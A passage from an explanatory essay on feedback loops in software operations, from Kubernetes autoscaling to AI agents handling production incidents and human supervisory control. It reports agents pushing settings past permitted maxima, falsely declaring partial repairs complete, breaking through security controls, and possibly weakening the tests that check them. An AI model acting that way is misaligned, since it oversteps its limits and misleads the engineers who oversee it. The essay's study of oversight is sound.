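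Delay is a problem here too, because new replicas take time to start. If the autoscaler counts all six replicas it has requested but uses a 90% reading from only the first four, it will scale up to nine.

### How well the control model fits software

The parts of a feedback loop are easy to find in these systems.

| Part | Internet sender | Reconciliation loop | Autoscaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | The network path | The replicas and their servers | The replicas and their traffic |
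| Sensor | Acknowledgements and a timer | Records of what is running | Average processor load |
| Setpoint | None | Three replicas | 60% load |
| Actuator | The window | The scheduler and the kubelets | The reconciliation loop |
| Dead time | At least one round trip | Time to detect the loss and start a replica | Time to measure the load and start replicas |

An internet sender has no setpoint because it gets no measurement of the network's free capacity. The network just drops packets when there is too much traffic, so the sender has to keep increasing its window until it loses a packet.

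The sensor can be a weak point too. Arslan writes that Kubernetes has little information about whether a database is healthy, since a program can be running without doing its job. His own controller queries the database directly to check whether it is accepting data, how far its copies lag behind and which settings it has loaded. The controller collects all these readings at the start of each pass. If it collected them at different times during the pass, it might see the database first as the main copy and then as a backup, and take two individually reasonable actions that conflict.

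Many things that software controllers change are also discrete. A controller can turn a ship's rudder by one degree or ten to match the size of the error, but it cannot partly promote a backup database to main copy. Arslan says that most decisions in his controllers are on/off. Some changes are also hard to repeat safely. Restarting a program twice does little harm, but if two controllers each promote a different backup, there are two main copies. Moving data or switching to a new main copy takes a sequence of steps, and a loop that only compares and corrects needs extra mechanisms to complete the sequence.

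A more basic difficulty is that nobody has a reliable model of the software being controlled. Minorsky could write an equation for a ship because its inertia changes little from day to day. A new version of a program may need twice the memory for each request, and some companies release new versions every day. In *A Hybrid Approach Combining Control Theory and AI for Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems* (2020), Caldas, Rodrigues and colleagues note that a control model of such software needs constant revision and that few software engineers know the mathematics.

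In their own solution, a second program retunes the controller as the system runs. On a prototype that monitors patients' vital signs, overshoot and final error both stayed below 3%. They used Minorsky's rule without the response to the rate of change, which engineers often leave out because it is hard to tune. The result suggests that control theory can work on software, but one prototype is much simpler than a company's whole set of servers.

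Engineers mostly test their loops instead of proving them stable. For *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues asked practitioners how they came to trust software that adjusts itself. Practitioners mentioned extensive testing 58 times and verification three times.

### The downtime allowance

The case for these loops gets stronger as customers expect fewer interruptions. Companies often state reliability as the percentage of time a service works. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so each target allows a fixed number of minutes of downtime.

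| Target | Downtime allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 hours 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes 12 seconds |
| 99.99% | 4 minutes 19 seconds |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds |

If an engineer takes ten minutes to wake up, open a laptop, find the fault and fix it, a service with a 99.9% availability target can have four such failures a month and still meet it. At 99.99%, a single failure uses more than twice the month's allowed downtime. At 99.999%, the allowance is 26 seconds, which would run out before most engineers had opened their laptops. A company with either of the stricter targets therefore cannot rely on a paged engineer as the normal way to correct faults.

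The argument depends on the chosen availability target. If an internal reporting tool only has to work 99% of the time, repairs can wait for an engineer. The argument also applies only to complete outages. When one of three replicas fails, the other two can usually keep the service running without anyone outside the company noticing, which gives the loop time to replace the lost replica before another fails.

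Traffic surges put a similar limit on the engineer. For someone who takes ten minutes to react, 8*T* is 80 minutes, as the previous section calculated. If demand rises and falls every 80 minutes, an engineer who only reacts to it makes the mismatch between demand and capacity worse, though the same engineer can remove about 94% of a daily swing. For a loop that measures the load and starts new replicas within two minutes, 8*T* is 16 minutes. The loop's advantage over the engineer is in handling surges that nobody expected.

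### Evidence from working systems

These calculations show why a loop should help, and Google has measured whether one does. Every program, or "job", on its servers has a limit on how much memory and processor time it may use. If the limit is too low, the job slows down or the system kills it for running out of memory. Engineers who set limits by hand therefore have good reason to set them high, which leaves expensive capacity idle.

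*Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the loop Google built to set these limits. The loop logs how much each job uses and passes the log to programs called recommenders, which estimate a suitable limit. Some recommenders combine machine learning on data from earlier runs with hand-tuned rules. An actuator then sends the new limits to the system that manages the servers. Autopilot can also change how many copies of a job run.

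The main measure is slack, which Google Research defines as the difference between a job's limit and what it uses. Manually managed jobs had 46% slack, and jobs under Autopilot had 23%. If these figures are shares of the limit, an engineer would give a job that uses 54 gigabytes of memory a limit of 100 gigabytes, and Autopilot would give it about 70, reserving about 30% less memory for the same work.

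Lower memory limits would normally cause more crashes, but Autopilot also cut the number of jobs with severe out-of-memory problems by a factor of ten. This makes the result much more convincing than the savings alone, which could have come from accepting more risk. The loop must have been better than the engineers at identifying which jobs needed the memory.

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Some teams chose to use Autopilot, and Google moved certain categories of job to it automatically. If those jobs were already more predictable, part of the gap comes from the jobs rather than the loop. Google was also evaluating its own system. By 2020 Autopilot managed jobs accounting for more than 48% of the company's resource use, but reaching that level took considerable effort. Google had to show teams what the system would recommend for them and let them plug in their own recommenders.

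Evidence from other companies is broader but weaker. Weyns and colleagues invited 355 practitioners to take a survey between November 2020 and July 2022, and 184 replied. Of these, 100 had worked with software that adjusts itself while running, most commonly through autoscaling. When asked about benefits, 25 mentioned lower costs, 21 mentioned robustness and 18 mentioned less work for engineers. The researchers reached respondents through their own professional networks and collected opinions about what the systems could do, so the survey cannot show how large the benefits are.

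The survey is more useful for showing how far companies had automated. Only 19 of the 100 respondents said that most of their systems were fully automated. Another 31 described theirs as semi-automated, and 47 had a mixture. One of the remaining three answered "fully-automated till first incident". Respondents cited human supervision 22 times as a reason to trust the systems, sometimes as a temporary measure until the engineers felt confident. Full automation was therefore unusual even among people who already used these loops, at least up to 2022.

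### What the loops leave to people

People have to choose the goals, such as keeping the load at 60% or allowing four minutes of outage a month. In Kubernetes, a controller may set the goal of a loop below it, as the autoscaler does, but Arslan considers it bad practice for a controller to change its own goal. Kephart and Chess expected self-managing systems to reduce human error overall but to magnify the effects of any mistake in the goals.

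People also write and maintain the controllers. Arslan says that automating a database moves its complexity into code that someone still has to understand. When that code goes wrong, the engineer may have to investigate Kubernetes, the database, the disks and the cloud provider at the same time. In the survey, 75 of the 100 experienced practitioners had difficulties with self-adjusting systems at least sometimes, and debugging and tuning were among the most common. A company that automates its routine repairs can therefore need fewer people for them but still need very skilled people for the rest.

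The rest is mostly faults that nobody has written a rule for. Suppose a new version of a program has a bug that crashes it on startup. The kubelet restarts the program and it crashes again. Kubernetes waits longer before each new attempt to save server time, but restarting the program will not fix the bug. Someone has to read the logs, identify the bad version and put the old one back. An engineer can write a rule for this too, and one participant in the survey described scripts that restore the previous version whenever a new one fails. Such a rule works only for failures that a test can detect. If the new version starts normally and then puts the wrong amount on every invoice, all three replicas will be running, so the reconciliation loop will not correct anything.

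## Giving AI agents the operator's decisions

AI agents can now do some of the work that fixed rules leave to engineers, such as finding out why a new version of a program keeps crashing. An agent reads the alerts, forms hypotheses about the cause and runs queries to test them. It then chooses an action, possibly one that nobody listed in advance.

Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) recorded one such repair in *SRE-Marathon* (SRE stands for site reliability engineering), on an online shop they ran as a test. At minute 62 of the run, they gave the checkout service a wrong version label while four other faults were active. By minute 65, an agent had picked out the relevant alerts, identified the service and the bad label, and restored the previous version. The service was healthy by minute 70.

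Another agent faced the same kind of fault in a second shop. It found the right service, then tried two configuration changes that did nothing and a patch that the test's safety rules blocked. It didn't restore the previous version until minute 52, too late for the repair to take effect before the researchers ended the fault themselves at minute 54.

A fixed rule that restores the old version whenever a new one fails would have handled both faults the same way. Agents are more useful for faults that nobody has written a rule for, but they are less consistent.

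### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained why a controller with few actions can handle only a few kinds of disturbance. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* presents the argument as a game played on a table whose rows are disturbances and whose columns are actions. One player picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The entry where they meet is the outcome, and the regulator wins if it is the desired one. Ashby first assumes that an action never gives the same outcome for two different disturbances.

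Suppose the rows are nine software faults, the columns are three possible repairs, and the regulator wants the outcome "healthy". Each column contains "healthy" at most once, so three repairs can deal with at most three of the nine faults. In general, with *D* disturbances and *R* actions:

number of different outcomes ≥ *D*/*R*

Ashby usually measures variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. The variety of outcomes is then at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of the regulator's actions. He called this the law of requisite variety. In one of his examples, a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and brightness needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

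A real repair can fix more than one kind of fault. Restarting a program, for example, can clear a memory leak, a stuck connection or a corrupted temporary file. Ashby allows for this by letting an outcome appear *k* times in a column, which lowers the limit to *D*/(*kR*). If each of the three repairs works for three faults, together they can cover all nine. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet copes with many different dangers. A few rules, such as restarting programs and adding replicas, can therefore handle many different problems.

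The remaining faults are those that no standard repair fixes. An agent can handle more of them because it can combine commands. With ten commands, it has 10,000 possible four-step sequences. This variety also makes the agent harder to predict, because an engineer who wants to know what it will do next has the same 10,000 sequences to consider and no rule to look up.

The law sets only a minimum, so an agent that can carry out the right repair may still choose the wrong one. Ashby also showed that a regulator can respond only to differences it has information about. If two faults look alike except in the database's logs, an agent without access to those logs cannot tell the faults apart, however many repairs it can carry out.

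### Tane's case for paging people last

Engineers on software teams usually take turns being on call, and an automatic alert can wake whoever is on duty at any hour. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should respond first and page a person only for faults that are genuinely new. He has a commercial interest, since he is building a product for this called polylane.

Tane mainly argues that companies designed alerting around scarce human attention. Only a person could investigate an alert, so engineers set thresholds high enough to let people sleep and accepted that they would miss weak signals, such as a 3% rise in the slowest response times.

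Suppose a company runs 1,000 checks, each check raises one false alarm a week, and dismissing a false alarm takes ten minutes. Dismissing them all would take about 167 hours a week, so someone would have to be working almost around the clock. A company that cannot staff this has to run fewer checks or make them less sensitive.

Tane's assumption that an agent's attention costs almost nothing is an exaggeration. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on broken software and found that the average cost of an attempted repair ranged from $0.81 to $6.27, depending on the agent. At $2 each, 1,000 investigations a week would cost $2,000. That is still much cheaper than staffing a desk day and night, and dismissing a false alarm should cost less than attempting a repair.

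He also argues that the amount of code is growing faster than people can look after it. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If faults per line stay the same, a team that handles every incident by hand has eight times as many to handle. Google made the same argument about toil, but agents now add to the workload as well as being a proposed way to handle it.

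In Tane's design, an incident goes through these steps:

1. Thousands of cheap automatic checks watch the system, and one of them raises an issue.
2. An agent decides whether the issue is real. It closes false alarms and records its reasons.
3. If the issue is real, the agent tests several hypotheses about the cause in parallel.
4. If it can fix the fault, it runs an automated repair or opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, with the evidence attached.
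5. If it cannot, it pages an engineer and hands over what it has found.

For repairs made through pull requests, Tane would take over the investigation from people, but a person still approves or rejects each one and so remains in the loop. The agent closes the loop by itself only when it runs an automated repair.

### An alarm at 2:33 a.m.

The team that runs the servers for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, uses an agent to investigate alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that fired one Sunday night at 2:33 a.m. because responses from one AI model were stopping partway through. The monitoring system opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program started an agent to work on it.

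The team has written 107 playbooks, each for one kind of situation. The agent starts with only an index of them and opens the full text of the one that matches the ticket. That night, it measured the failures, classified them and worked through the possible explanations. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, it posted its diagnosis that customers were affected and that the cause was either a bug or a capacity problem. It had ruled out the other explanations, and it linked each claim to the query behind it.

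The on-call engineer read this and decided whether to escalate the problem or have the bug fixed. The agent had taken the measurements and done most of the analysis, but a person still chose the correction. That division is typical of the team's work, in which 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. When several agents see the same incident, a shared record makes them file one escalation instead of ten.

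An incident at Anthropic shows the remaining steps. At 10 p.m. a colleague told an engineer that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. An agent found that the tests had disappeared that morning, when someone turned on a feature flag, a switch that enables a piece of code. It advised that the flag was safe to turn off. The colleague turned it off, and three minutes later the agent confirmed that errors were back to normal.

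### What companies report

Anthropic's agent is the first responder when the company's system for building and testing code breaks. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the fastest cases it names the cause within four minutes. Most often, it proposes fixes as pull requests, which an engineer reviews, merges and deploys. A separate agent, with the engineer's permissions, can turn feature flags up or down by itself as new code goes out. Anthropic is describing its own product and gives no figure for how often the first analysis is right. Somarouthu doesn't give one either, though he mentions hundreds of stored corrections against thousands of completed runs.

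*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair routers, switches and other network equipment at a large cloud provider. One agent classifies the incident, another writes a repair plan, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and undoes the change if the check fails. Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure networks, reports that the system resolves over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without a person and has cut repair times from hours to minutes. He also reports that it takes unnecessary action in less than 5% of cases.

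Malik doesn't say how many incidents the system handled or what share fell into the supported categories. If half did, the agents resolved about 45% of all incidents. The agents also work from playbooks that the system extracts by observing engineers' past repairs. So the 90% resolution rate mostly shows that agents can repeat repairs people have already worked out. That is valuable, but Malik says new faults still need people.

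TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* cites a survey by Bob Laliberte, an analyst at TheCube Research. In May 2026, he asked 330 IT professionals how they used AI in networking decisions.

| How respondents used AI | Usual result of his earlier surveys | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts only | 20% | 1.2% |
| Recommendations only | 60% | 10% |
| Recommendations, with automation that a person triggers | Not listed separately | 60% |
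| Autonomous actions | 20% | 28.5% |

Autonomous action has grown, but most respondents still have a person start the repair. When asked for the biggest barrier to letting agents act alone, 59.7% chose trust or the time needed to validate the technology. Respondents described their own practices, and a company that lets AI reset one kind of switch could count as autonomous.

### Cooling Google's data centres

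Google made the same change, from advice to direct control, before companies had agents built on language models. In 2016 its AI laboratory, DeepMind, trained neural networks on data from thousands of sensors in the company's data centres. The networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and human operators decided whether to follow the recommendations. DeepMind reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%.

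The operators said carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) describe a new version that needed no manual steps. Every five minutes it read the sensors, dropped any action it had low confidence in, and sent the best remaining action to the data centre. A local control system checked each instruction against its own safety limits before applying it. Over nine months, the savings grew from 12% to about 30%. The engineers had kept the system within a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

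MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) described the algorithm as managing the cooling "all by itself". The operators were still on the loop, because they supervised the system and could switch it off at any time.

Cooling is better suited to AI control than incident response is. Sensors measure energy use and temperature continuously, so their readings soon show whether an action helped. Most corrections adjust a pump or a valve, and the controller can revise a poor one five minutes later. An agent that repairs software often has to judge success from indirect signs, and some of its actions, such as deleting data, are permanent.

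### Independent tests of agents

Researchers who plant faults and check the repairs have mostly found lower success rates than the companies report. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) found that agents resolved only 11.4% of its site-reliability scenarios. On *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026), leading models still scored below 50% at diagnosing Kubernetes incidents in May 2026. Agents did better on *SREGym* (Tian et al., 2026), which gave them up to 30 minutes per problem, and the best repaired 78.5% of its failures.

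The newest of these benchmarks is *Incident-Arena*, from October 2026. Fu and colleagues built 20 tasks on realistic business applications and ran 3,000 trials. Each agent had an hour to repair a live system while simulated users kept sending requests. A repair passed only if the service stayed healthy under traffic, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, and the agent left protected data and settings alone. The best combination of model and settings passed 64.3% of the time.

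Agents made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials they made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those trials passed. The pass rate depended heavily on what the agent did after completing the fix.

| After the full fix | Trials | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Made no further changes | 638 | 69.6% |
| Made further changes | 931 | 53.0% |
| Declared the repair finished within 2 minutes | 441 | 71.7% |
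| Declared it finished after 2 to 10 minutes | 782 | 59.9% |
| Declared it finished after 10 minutes or more | 143 | 18.6% |

Some of the agents that made further changes were overshooting, like a thermostat working from old readings. In 38 trials, an agent corrected a limit on database connections and then raised it past the permitted maximum. Other agents stopped once the fault was gone, leaving behind a backlog of work or duplicate records. Task difficulty might explain part of the pattern in the table, since hard tasks take longer and agents are more likely to keep trying on them, but Fu and colleagues also found the pattern when they compared trials of the same task. On eleven of the twelve tasks with enough data, agents that stopped within two minutes of their last correct change passed more often than those that waited five minutes or more.

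More computing effort raised the pass rate only slightly. Across the eight models with five effort settings, the rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per attempt more than doubled.

These results are consistent with Malik's 90%, because his figure covers familiar faults with tested playbooks, while Fu and colleagues chose tasks that target weaknesses in current models. They didn't measure how engineers would do on the same tasks, but they cite DBA-Bench, a database repair benchmark on which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios and the best automated system 17.9%.

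*SREGym* gives agents incidents to solve separately, but real faults can overlap. In *SRE-Marathon*, about sixty faults arrived over an hour, with roughly six active at a time. The agents ran every two minutes and had to work out from a stream of alerts which symptoms belonged together. For each fault, an agent earned a third of a point for linking it to an alert, a third for locating its cause and a third for repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time.

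A fixed set of rules with no AI came second, with 33.5. The winner also used rules to group the alerts and called a language model only once per turn, to diagnose the fault and plan the repair. Some agents made the service worse than it was in a run with no repairs, and in the worst case users suffered 50% more errors and delays.

The test was deliberately harsh. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, and the test used two cheaper models rather than the strongest available. On a run with only five faults, one agent handled 16.7% of them from alert to repair, compared with none in the full run. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how the best agents would do under ordinary conditions. They suggest, though, that an agent able to handle one incident may fail when several happen at once, which is also when a company is shortest of engineers.

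### The same loop in programming

Programmers' work is changing in a similar way. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built a product without writing any of its code by hand. The team started with an empty project in August 2025. Five months later the project had about a million lines, all written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and three engineers had overseen about 1,500 pull requests. The "harness" is everything around the agent that guides and checks it, such as tests, rules, tools and documents.

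Given a bug report, Codex reproduces the bug in its own copy of the application. It writes a fix, operates the application to check that the fix works, and opens a pull request. Other agents review the change, and Codex revises it until they approve it. People may also review the change, but Codex can merge it without their review.

This is a feedback loop with measurable targets. An engineer can give Codex a setpoint, such as a service starting in under 800 milliseconds. Codex can read the application's logs and timings, so it can keep changing the code until the measured time meets the target. The team also wrote automatic checks on the code's structure, with error messages that explain to the agent how to fix each violation.

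The engineers work in an outer loop. When Codex fails, they ask what tool or rule is missing and have Codex add it. At first they spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. Later they wrote their standards down as rules and had agents regularly check for violations and fix them.

Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but he gives no defect rates or comparison with another team. OpenAI sells Codex. He says the team doesn't yet know whether the structure of such a program will hold up over years.

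*Harness Engineering Is Cybernetics* (@odysseus0z, 2026) compares Lopopolo's engineers to the worker who adjusted a steam engine's valve before Watt's governor, and says that the worker's job changed from turning the valve to designing the governor. In fact, Boulton and Watt's firm designed the governor, not the attendants who had turned the valves. OpenAI's programmers had the skills to move to the outer loop, but not everyone whose work a controller takes over will be able to do the same.

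*Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Lopopolo's post published on Martin Fowler's website, says that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and need not eliminate it. Lopopolo would probably agree, since his team still sets priorities and checks the results.

Such a loop is safer in programming than in operations. Codex can try a bad fix in a private copy of the application, see it fail and start again without customers noticing. An agent responding to an incident tries its fixes on the system that customers are using.

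### Hochstein's objection

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability on his blog Surfing Complexity, replied to Tane there in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects some teams to adopt Tane's proposal and agents to fix many of their incidents, but he worries about the incidents that agents fail to fix. Tane assumes that the agent will recognise a new kind of fault and page someone. Hochstein thinks it may instead try several repairs that make things worse, so that people arrive late to a harder problem.

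In the earlier example, replicas keep retrying requests to an overloaded database. An agent that detects the high load might add replicas, which increases the strain, then raise the database's connection limit, and finally restart the database, which clears its cache and slows it further. If the agent pages an engineer only after all this, she has to find the original retry problem and also work out the effects of three changes she didn't make. Each change may have helped or hurt, which gives eight combinations to consider. If the agent is still running, it may also undo her repairs as she makes them.

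Hochstein uses Ashby's law to explain why this is hard to avoid. A controller has to be complex to handle many kinds of faults, and complex controllers are harder for people to understand when they go wrong. He expects better models to make this worse, because more capable agents may pursue their goals in ways that no colleague would, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke through security controls. A reader commented on his post that automatic repairs can also hide a fault's cause, which makes it harder to diagnose when people have to step in.

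How much this matters depends on how often agents fail and how bad the failures are. Suppose a team has 100 incidents a month and an engineer takes an hour to fix each one. An agent that fixes 90 of them in five minutes each reduces total downtime unless the other ten take more than about nine hours each. If it fixes only 64, close to the best score on *Incident-Arena*, the gain disappears once the other 36 average a little over two and a half hours. Total downtime may also be the wrong measure, because one nine-hour outage can do far more harm to a hospital or a bank than nine one-hour outages.

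### How to keep a failed repair from making things worse

The most direct remedy for an agent's faulty change is to undo it. Malik's system saves a device's configuration before changing it and restores it automatically if later checks fail. In the database example, the engineer would then face only the original fault. But restoring a configuration doesn't undo everything. In 507 of the failed trials in *Incident-Arena*, damage from the fault, such as duplicate or inconsistent records, remained at the end.

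A team can also limit how much an agent may do. Malik's system caps how often the agents act and how many devices they may affect at once. If too many repairs fail in one category of incident, the agents lose some freedom to act in that category. A limit of one change before paging a person would leave the engineer in the example with one change to examine instead of three. But it would also rule out many useful repairs, since twelve of the twenty tasks in *Incident-Arena* had more than one fault.

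Engineers disagree about how tight such limits should be. Jonathan Lebert of the consultancy Booz Allen told TechTarget that agents should decide what to do next, while conventional programs check and carry out the actions. The analyst Jim Frey pointed out that earlier tools relied on static rules that people had to update by hand, whereas agents are attractive because they adapt. Ashby's law gives some support to both views, because forbidding an action makes the agent easier to predict but may leave it unable to repair some faults.

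Early escalation would best answer Hochstein, because it brings people in before the agent has changed much. Malik's agents call for help when their confidence is low or when an incident looks unlike past ones. That works only if the agent can tell that it is failing, and the evidence on this is discouraging. On the tasks with several faults, agents declared the repair complete in 549 of the 595 trials in which they had made only part of it. *Incident-Arena* scored repairs and gave no credit for asking for help, so agents might escalate more often in a real deployment.

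A team could set a timer to page a person whenever a service has been unhealthy for ten minutes, without relying on the agent's judgement or reports. The timer depends on what its sensor measures, though, so it would not react to a fault that puts the wrong amount on every invoice.

Engineers also need a way to stop the agent so that they don't have to fight it for control. Google's cooling operators could leave AI control, and the older rules then took over and kept the building cool. For an unfamiliar software fault there are usually no older rules to fall back on, so engineers who switch the agent off have to take over partway through an incident they have just joined.

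## The case for keeping a human supervisor

Under supervisory control, machines run the fast feedback loops, and a person plans their work, watches it, intervenes when it goes wrong and learns from the results. Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who did much to develop the idea, doesn't treat it as a step toward full automation. He writes in his short essay *Automation* that automation has not replaced people and never will, and that some combination of people and machines does better than either alone.

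The essay contains no measurements, and the claim cannot hold for every loop. A driver who tried to help stability control choose which wheel to brake would only delay it. The claim is more plausible for a whole journey, because the driver can see a flooded road ahead and the braking computer has no sensor for that.

### Teaching a robot arm to remove a nut

Supervisory control suits work that differs each time, such as repairs on the seabed. In the 1970s divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could build a robot able to do such repairs alone. T. L. Brooks, at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, developed a controller for a robot arm, called SUPERMAN, that let an operator program the arm as the work required. To remove a nut from a bolt, she moved the arm through the job once and pressed buttons to record these steps:

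1. Grip the nut and give it half a turn.
2. Pull it away from the bolt and measure the force.
3. If the force is above a set limit, the nut is still on the bolt, so let go, return to the start and repeat.
4. If the force is below the limit, the nut is free, so stop.

The computer measures the force and chooses the next step, so it closes the loop. The operator could save the program and use it on any other nut, whatever its position. She could also combine it with a program that put the nut in a box, and run both with one button.

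Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, lists the human supervisor's tasks as planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. For example, suppose a robot arm is programmed to repeat the steps for removing a nut until the force drops. If the nut has rusted onto the bolt, the force never drops and the program repeats forever. The operator has to notice this, stop the arm, and take over or record a better program.

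The arrangement also deals with dead time. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so if an operator steers an untethered vehicle by sound from 1,500 metres above, her command takes a second to arrive and the result takes another second to come back. Adding her own delay of a quarter of a second makes *T* 2.25 seconds and 8*T* 18 seconds. By the earlier calculation, she would make an 18-second wobble somewhat worse. A computer on the vehicle can correct the wobble without waiting for her, so the delay matters only when she gives it a new task.

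### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank, also writing about undersea robots, listed ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. The table's last column gives the person's position in the terms introduced earlier.

| Level | What the computer does | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
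| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | On the loop if she keeps asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Mostly out of the loop |
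| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

An AI agent that opens a pull request and waits for an engineer to approve it is at level 5. A weapon that gives its operator half a second to override it is at level 6, but so is a program that waits an hour for an engineer's veto. The level alone therefore gives little idea of how much control the person has.

A single number for the level of automation also cannot describe a task split between a computer and a person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

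| System | Gathers information | Analyses it | Chooses the action | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrigation canal | Person | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Google's cooling, 2016 | Computer | Computer | Person, on the computer's advice | Person |
| Google's cooling, 2018 | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Kiro's incident agent | Computer | Computer | Person | Person |

The canal has no obvious place on the ten-level scale, because the computer chooses every action but cannot carry any of them out.

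Parasuraman and colleagues would decide how far to automate each stage by asking first how the change affects the person's performance, then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. Under this test, a team might let an agent gather and analyse all the evidence about a fault but leave the choice of repair to an engineer. This would save most of the time the engineer spends on the task, but the engineer would still have to think about what was wrong.

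### What the levels leave out

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a single scale covers only cases in which more automation means less human control. A text from STS Roundtable includes his criticism and quotes Sheridan's remark in 2000 that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". Stability control is a good counterexample. It takes over some of the braking but gives the driver of a skidding car more control, because the car goes where she steers it.

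Another objection is that levels describe what the machine may do but not how the person and the machine work together. Suppose two agents each restart a database and then inform an engineer, which puts both at level 7. The first agent sends its engineer the evidence, the explanations it ruled out and a way to undo the change. The second sends only "database restarted". If the restart doesn't help, the first engineer can continue from where the agent stopped, while the second has to start the investigation again.

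Handing over control also needs design work. In Brooks's system, the operator could take over by pulling on the control stick, but the stick's position might not match the arm's. If the arm had followed the stick immediately, it would have jerked to match. The controller therefore had a separate "takeover" state to deal with the mismatch before she continued. An engineer who takes over from an agent during an incident has a similar problem, because her understanding of the system may not reflect the agent's changes.

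Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) warn in *From Assistance to Agency* that if it is unclear whether an agent or the on-call engineer has authority during an incident, repairs may be delayed or the two may act against each other. Assigning the agent a numbered level of autonomy doesn't prevent this. The team has to decide which of them may act at each point and how the other finds out.

These objections count against using the levels as a complete design, but not against having a supervisor. The teamwork objection implies that her role is more demanding. Parasuraman and colleagues accept part of this point, writing that automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work.

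### Why practitioners prefer supervision to approval

Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022) report in *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* that practitioners want people "on the loop", as supervisors, because having a person approve every correction slows the loop down. A supervisor also makes the system easier to trust and helps prevent both misuse and disuse (leaving a useful system switched off).

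The bottleneck appears well before the reviewer runs out of time. Suppose she takes ten minutes per request on average, so she can handle six an hour. If requests arrive at random and the review times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives these average waits before she starts on a request:

| Requests per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 50 minutes |
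| 6 or more | Grows without limit |

At five requests an hour, the average correction takes an hour to get through review, even though the reviewer is idle for ten minutes of each hour. That hour is dead time, and an agent that diagnoses faults in four minutes does not shorten it.

The evidence for this preference is fairly thin. Weyns and colleagues based their guidelines on answers from 113 practitioners in an early round of the industry survey described above. Twenty participants at a research symposium then turned the answers into guidelines in a day. When asked about opportunities that companies were not yet using, respondents made ten comments about autonomous operation and only one about interaction between people and machines, so some of them may want less supervision in the long run. Still, some respondents in the later round trusted these systems because people supervised them,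 which fits the guideline.

As users of AI agents gain experience, they seem to shift partly from approving actions to supervising the agents. Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agents more often.

### Bounded autonomy in release pipelines

A build and release pipeline automatically compiles new code, tests it and puts it into service. Agents now work in many of these pipelines, usually within narrow limits. Barnes and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority an agent might have. Data-plane authority lets it act within a single run, for example by writing a patch for a failed test or rerunning the test. Control-plane authority lets it change the pipeline's rules, such as who must approve a release or how many errors trigger a return to the old version.

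A review of research prototypes and of commercial products from companies including GitHub, GitLab, Amazon and Google found none that let an agent change the rules without human approval. Repairnator, an early research system, is typical. It watches for failed builds, writes a patch and submits it as a pull request for a person to review. OpenAI's team that builds with Codex goes further by letting Codex merge changes without human review.

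Barnes and colleagues say that their paper is not a systematic review and that it relies partly on vendors' documentation, which may be incomplete or written as marketing. The paper is better evidence of how companies describe their products than of how customers configure them.

The difference between writing code and editing the tests that check it resembles the difference between inner and outer loops. A bad patch is a single bad change that the tests or a reviewer may stop, while weakened tests affect every later change as well. In the systems that Barnes and colleagues examined, safety came mostly from such controls around the agent, and none of the systems had formally verified how its agent would behave. An agent with permission to edit those controls could therefore remove its main safeguard.

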